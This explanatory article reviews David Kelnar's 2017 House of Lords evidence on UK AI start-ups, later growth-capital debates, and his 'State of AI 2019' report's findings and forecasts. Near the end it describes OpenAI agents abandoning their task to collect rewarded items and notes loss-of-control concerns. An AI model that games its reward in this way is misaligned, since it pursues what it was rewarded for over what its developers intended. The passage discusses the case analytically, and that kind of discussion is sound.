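The committee published its report on 16 April 2018 and cited Kelnar on the growth in start-ups and on spin-outs. On start-ups, it printed his founding rate beside two counts of British AI companies, one of more than 200 from the government's AI review and one of about 600 from Digital Catapult, a technology centre. MMC's figure of over 400 falls between them, which shows how much these totals depend on what people count. On spin-outs, the committee quoted his explanation at length and called the Imperial pilot promising. It asked the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, to turn the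 idea of clear, common spin-out policies into advice for universities.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence quoted Burbidge's statement that there was "no shortage of capital at every stage" but sided with Kinsey, concluding that start-ups lacked the investment to scale up. It recommended reserving part of the new £2.5 billion for growing AI companies. Kelnar's position had been between Burbidge's and Kinsey's. He told the peers that the best AI companies could find capital, but he also asked for more of it.

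Members also agreed with Kelnar that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage, but cited other witnesses in support. They wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with enough money and power to do so, and warned that regulators might have to ban opaque systems in sensitive areas if companies failed to make them intelligible. They also proposed five ethical principles that could support regulation later. Their closest recommendation to Kelnar's investor duty was that grant-giving bodies should make AI researchers show they had considered how others might misuse their work.

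Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Viscount Chandos cited MMC as saying that only 10% of the companies it considered funding were pure AI developers. According to the transcript of Kelnar's evidence, 10% was the share of all UK AI start-ups that were developing core technology. The mistake matters because the companies MMC considered funding would partly reflect its own preferences, while Kelnar was describing the whole industry. It barely affected Chandos's argument that almost every company would soon use AI.

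Chandos, who chaired the investment committee of a charitable foundation that invested in venture capital funds, was also sceptical of Burbidge's optimism about money. In the latest year with full data, venture capital firms had raised $6 billion in the EU, against $26 billion in the United States and more than $30 billion in China. He thought bigger funds also gave founders better advice because they could afford more staff.

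### Growth capital in 2026

The complaint had changed little by 2025. That February, Baroness Stowell, who chaired another Lords committee, warned in UK Parliament's *UK risks becoming an incubator economy* that British start-ups were developing new products and then "selling out or moving abroad". In a June debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025), peers heard of a $30 billion gap between the UK and Silicon Valley in funding rounds above $100 million.

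On 14 April 2026 Simon Menashy, a partner at MMC, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee he thought the top 5% of growing British AI companies could raise an "almost infinite" amount, but that about 85% of growth-stage money came from abroad. He scored the UK ten out of ten for talent and seven for early-stage funding, with lower scores as companies grew. He considered the London market for listing shares "fairly non-functional".

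Burbidge had therefore been partly right in 2017, since the strongest companies could find money. The disagreement is now more about how foreign investment affects a company. Burbidge had told the Lords that overseas investors did not necessarily insist that companies leave Britain. Phill Robinson, who appeared alongside Menashy, said that American investors often asked founders to move to the United States. If the founders leave, they may take with them much of the money and experience that Kelnar expected them to recycle.

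Menashy still agreed with Kelnar about takeovers. He said France had killed off its young start-up scene for several years by blocking a few acquisitions two decades earlier, and he was glad that Britain had not yet done the same. He thought the visa routes mostly existed but that start-ups struggled to use them. He praised the expansion of the British Business Bank, Kelnar's other request, for increasing early-stage funding.

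Menashy most wanted investment from British pensions. Karim Palant of UK Private Capital, the industry's trade body, told the same hearing that British pension savers provided between 1% and 1.5% of the investment in UK venture and growth funds, while foreign pension savers provided about 22%. Some large British schemes had begun to invest hundreds of millions of pounds, but Menashy said many others were waiting to see whether ministers would weaken or delay the reforms.

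## The State of AI 2019 report and its forecasts

MMC published Kelnar's *The State of AI 2019: Divergence* on 5 March 2019. The 148-page report explains how AI works, then covers adoption by companies, advances in the technology, the market for specialists, Europe's start-ups and the effects on society. It draws on 400 discussions. MMC gave almost the same number for its 2017 report, so it is unclear how many were new.

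Each chapter has separate recommendations for executives, entrepreneurs, investors and policy-makers. MMC also produced a companion, *The AI Playbook*, a step-by-step guide to using AI in a company. Kelnar's findings reached more people through a keynote talk and a slide deck of highlights, which MMC released that June.

*The State of AI 2019* is separate from the similarly named *State of AI Report*, an annual review that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started in 2018.

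The "divergence" of the title is a growing gap between leaders and laggards in AI, among both countries and companies. Kelnar based the claim about companies partly on a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. It found that 88% of the businesses furthest ahead with AI had raised their spending on it in the past year, compared with 19% of those with little adoption or understanding. Some gap was almost inevitable, because the researchers had grouped the businesses partly by how much AI they used, and companies that ignore AI rarely increase their spending on it.

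### The 40% finding

The report's best-known result is in chapter 7. Kelnar's team started with 2,830 companies that others had described as AI start-ups, in 13 European countries. (Kelnar calls them all EU countries, but Norway is not a member.) The team reviewed each company's activities, focus and funding. beSpacific's *The hype vs the facts about startups using AI* quotes Kelnar telling Forbes that this meant looking at "their materials, their product, the website and product documents".

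A company passed if the team found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition", meaning that AI was an important part of what it offered customers. According to MMC Ventures, 1,580 companies passed, or 56% of the total. Kelnar rounded the number up to 1,600 and described the share as approximately 60%, which left the widely quoted 40% that failed. That figure was slightly low, because 1,250 companies failed, or 44%.

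People also disagree about what counts as AI. TechRound's *40% of AI startups don’t actually use AI in their products* quotes an Imperial College academic, Julio Amador Diaz Lopez, as saying that most people don't know what the term means. Gousto, the recipe box firm in MMC's own portfolio, passed because it uses AI to decide what customers see on its website and how boxes move through its facilities. A stricter analyst might have left it out because its customers are buying food. MMC published a map of the British companies that passed, so readers could dispute those decisions, but it did not name the companies that failed.

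Journalists made the finding sound stronger than it was. Barclays' press release, *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019), said that 40% of "AI" companies "demonstrate little evidence of AI". Information Age's *40% of Europe’s artificial intelligence start-ups found to lack AI* is similarly careful in its opening sentence, but not in its headline. Other headlines went further, including Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI* and Slashdot's *40% of 'AI Startups' in Europe Don't Actually Use AI, Claims Report*. The Financial Times wrote that two-fifths "do not use any AI programs in their products", according to an extract in the blog post *Europe's AI start-ups often do not use AI*.

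MMC's review could not establish that a company used no AI. A company might also fail the review because AI played only a minor part in its product or because it had not described its technology publicly. Kelnar told the Financial Times that many of the start-ups planned to develop machine learning, so some may have been at an early stage. MMC did not publish a breakdown of the 1,250 companies that failed.

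Some commentators also assumed that the founders had been exaggerating. Nikolas Kairinos, who ran the AI company Fountech, argued in *Why cashing in on the AI hype could prove risky* that the report had revealed how many companies were "cashing in on the hype". But Kelnar pointed out, in comments reported by HEC Paris, that third-party analytics websites had often applied the AI label. The Quint noted that it was unclear how many of the companies had misled their customers. The finding is therefore better evidence that AI labels were unreliable than that founders were dishonest. However, Kelnar thought most of the start-ups would have known how these websites classified them, and they had little reason to complain if the label helped them raise money.

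### The funding premium

HEC Paris wrote that companies labelled as AI start-ups could attract between 15% and 50% more funding than other technology firms. This range probably comes from Kelnar's comparison of median funding rounds, which used Crunchbase data. Since 2015, AI companies had raised larger rounds than other software companies at every stage from seed to Series C. Because he compared medians, a few very large deals would not have distorted the result.

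Kelnar gave several reasons why AI companies raised more, including the longer time they needed to build a first product, the high pay of specialists and the larger teams that complex installations required. These all increase the funding a company needs, so the comparison does not show that a software company could raise 15% more by adding "AI" to its website.

Kelnar also thought that too many investors were chasing too few AI companies, an explanation closer to investors paying a premium for the AI label itself. The gap in round sizes was already shrinking as founders started more AI companies. By then, one in 12 new European start-ups had AI at its core, up from one in 50 in 2013. Kelnar advised investors to consider whether they were willing to "overpay".

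### The UK's share of European start-ups

MMC put the UK's share of Europe's AI start-ups at about half in 2017 and 30% in 2019 (479 out of 1,580).

A real fall of that size is hard to believe. If 400 British companies made up half of the total in 2017, there were about 400 in the rest of Europe. MMC counted 1,101 there for the 2019 report, so the number outside Britain would have had to nearly triple in less than two years. The British count grew about as expected. At Kelnar's earlier figure of 73 new companies a year, 400 companies would have become 473 after one year.

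The most likely explanation for the drop in the UK's share from a half to a third is that MMC searched the rest of Europe more thoroughly the second time. A London firm would have known British companies best when it began. Kelnar wrote in 2019 that the UK's share had only "slightly reduced", based on a chart of changes over six years in which France and Germany had gained. He warned that Brexit could speed up the decline by making it harder to hire from the EU, which supplied one in five of London's technology workers. He may have been right, but the drop between MMC's two counts is not evidence that he was.

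### The adoption forecast

Kelnar forecast that two thirds of large companies would have "live AI initiatives" within 24 months, by early 2021. He based this on a survey in which the research firm Gartner asked 2,882 respondents about their organisations' plans for AI. Of the respondents, 14% said their organisations had already deployed it, 23% planned to within 12 months and 25% in 12 to 24 months. A further 29% expected to take two to three years, and 9% had no interest.

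The first three groups add up to 62%. Kelnar's forecast assumed that every organisation would carry out its plan on time. He called the result "nearly two thirds" in chapter 4 but "two thirds" in the summary, and the press release also used "two thirds". He used the same reasoning to predict that over a third of enterprises would have deployed AI by the end of 2019, and to suggest that AI might be the fastest paradigm shift in the history of technology.

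Companies often postpone or cancel technology projects, and a plan for two years' time may not even have a budget. Another Gartner result should have made Kelnar cautious. Only 14% of respondents said their organisation had deployed AI, but when asked about particular applications, 26% said it used chatbots and 26% said it used AI to automate processes. The answers clearly depended a lot on the question, perhaps because some respondents counted trials or did not think of a chatbot as AI.

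Official statistics give a more consistent measure. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses whether they use at least one technology from a list that includes machine learning, speech recognition and image recognition. It defines a large business as one with at least 250 employees.

| Year | Large EU businesses using AI | All EU businesses with 10 or more employees using AI |
|---|---|---|
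| 2021 | 28% | 8% |
| 2023 | 30% | 8% |
| 2024 | 41% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 55% | 20% |

By this measure, adoption in 2021 was less than half Kelnar's forecast, and it was still below 62% four years after his deadline. If adoption among Gartner's respondents had matched the Eurostat figure for 2021, only about three in ten of those planning to deploy AI within two years would have done so.

The two surveys are not directly comparable. Gartner's survey covered the whole world, including Asia, where adoption was higher, and its respondents included government agencies and charities as well as companies. Eurostat's figures exclude the UK, which had left the EU by 2021. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that the forecast was wrong even allowing for them.

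The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 9% of British businesses were using AI in September 2023 and about 23% two years later. Its survey includes very small firms, which lowers both figures.

Kelnar was more accurate about how adoption would happen. He expected companies to rent ready-made AI over the internet instead of building their own, and most came to use language models this way. The sharp rise in the Eurostat figures came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let employees use AI without help from a data science team. Kelnar also expected buyers to favour specialist start-ups at first, but thought they might return to their established software suppliers once those suppliers had added AI to their products. Microsoft and Google have since built AI assistants into their office software.

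### What the report foresaw about generative AI

The State of AI 2019, published more than three years before ChatGPT, predicts in its introduction that generative AI "will reshape media and society". Kelnar was mainly thinking of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which researchers had proposed in 2014.

A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, trained against each other. In a GAN that makes pictures, the generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or artificial. During training, the generator gets better at producing convincing images and the discriminator gets better at spotting artificial ones. This continues until the discriminator is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

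Kelnar expected realistic fake video to become cheap to make. He described how advertisers could film a celebrity once and then generate versions in other languages. He also profiled Synthesia, a young London company already doing something similar.

He also expected GANs to generate text and music, but modern chatbots developed from a different technology. Most image generators moved from GANs to diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step.

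Kelnar discussed the forerunners of modern chatbots in the same chapter, under the heading of transfer learning. This means adapting a network that has already learned one task to another, which requires much less new data. Kelnar called 2018 a breakthrough year for applying it to language. One system, ULMFiT, needed only 100 labelled examples to match systems trained on 100 times as much data. OpenAI had also built a general language model, the first GPT (though Kelnar did not name it), that beat specialised ones at several tasks.

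Kelnar had therefore identified the right research, but he did not connect it with his forecast about generative AI. He listed text generation as one of five uses for the new language models, alongside tasks such as classifying documents and judging whether a review was positive. He did not anticipate how much more capable these models would become when developers trained larger versions on more text. He also wrongly described Google's BERT, another of the new language models, as based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

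His hardware forecast was less accurate. Kelnar announced a "post-GPU era", in which processors designed for AI would replace graphics chips, and gave the British chip maker Graphcore as a leading example. Nvidia's graphics processors remained the usual choice for training large models, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024.

### Risks and recommendations

Chapter 8 covers five risks to society, starting with job losses. Kelnar cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. He accepted that growth in other work had more than made up for past job losses in British farming and manufacturing. But he thought AI might displace people too quickly for them to find new jobs, partly because it would affect office work and manual work at the same time. He gave truck driving and telemarketing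 as examples of jobs that AI could automate completely. Language models have since made writing and programming look at least as exposed to automation.

The section on bias has the strongest evidence. Kelnar reported research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was up to 1% for lighter-skinned men, 7% for lighter-skinned women, 12% for darker-skinned men and 35% for darker-skinned women. One likely cause was the training data, since more than 75% of the faces in a popular collection were male and 80% were lighter-skinned. Kelnar recommended more representative data, more diverse development teams and proper testing before release.

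Kelnar warned that convincing fake media would not only deceive people directly but also let anyone dismiss a genuine recording as artificial, a concern that has become more important since. He was also worried about surveillance, including software that recognises people by the way they walk. In discussing it, he repeated the mistake he had made in his adoption forecast. He wrote in the chapter that China "intends to combine" live recognition with social scoring, but in the summary he wrote that China was already doing so.

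Kelnar was concerned that governments might start more wars if autonomous weapons let them send machines instead of soldiers. Sending machines would reduce casualties only for the side that has them, which is partly why it is dangerous.

He had also named concentrated economic power as a harm when he spoke to the Lords in 2017. In 2019 he predicted that AI would help a few "super-competitors" stay dominant for longer, partly through the data network effects that MMC looked for in start-ups. He discussed this as a change in markets and did not include it in the list of risks. In chapter 7 he advised start-ups to pursue the same advantage by putting new customers ahead of short-term revenue.

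His recommendations relied mostly on voluntary action, in line with his earlier doubts about broad regulation. He advised executives and entrepreneurs to adopt ethical frameworks. He wanted investors to question founders about ethical risks, as he had told the Lords, and to check that they follow good regulatory practice. He recommended that policy-makers work with experts on bias and "highlight non-compliance", hold a public debate about privacy and security, and help technology and media companies develop ways to establish what is genuine. None of the chapter's advice to policy-makers deals with job losses or autonomous weapons.

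The State of AI 2019 has one sentence on loss of control, in which Kelnar wrote that the risk of "killer robots" turning against their masters "may be overstated". He gave no reason. "Killer robots" describes a weak version of the concern, because an AI system would not need a robot body or any hostility to people to cause serious harm.

In his technology chapter, Kelnar described how OpenAI's researchers had rewarded AI agents for collecting items that would help them finish a task faster, and the agents abandoned the task to collect the items. He treated this as a practical difficulty in designing rewards. Many AI safety researchers see such cases as small examples of a much larger problem, in which a powerful system pursues what its developers rewarded instead of what they wanted. In the same chapter, Kelnar wrote that reinforcement learning could free AI from the limits of human knowledge.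 He promised to explore this "profound implication" in chapter 8, but did not return to it there.
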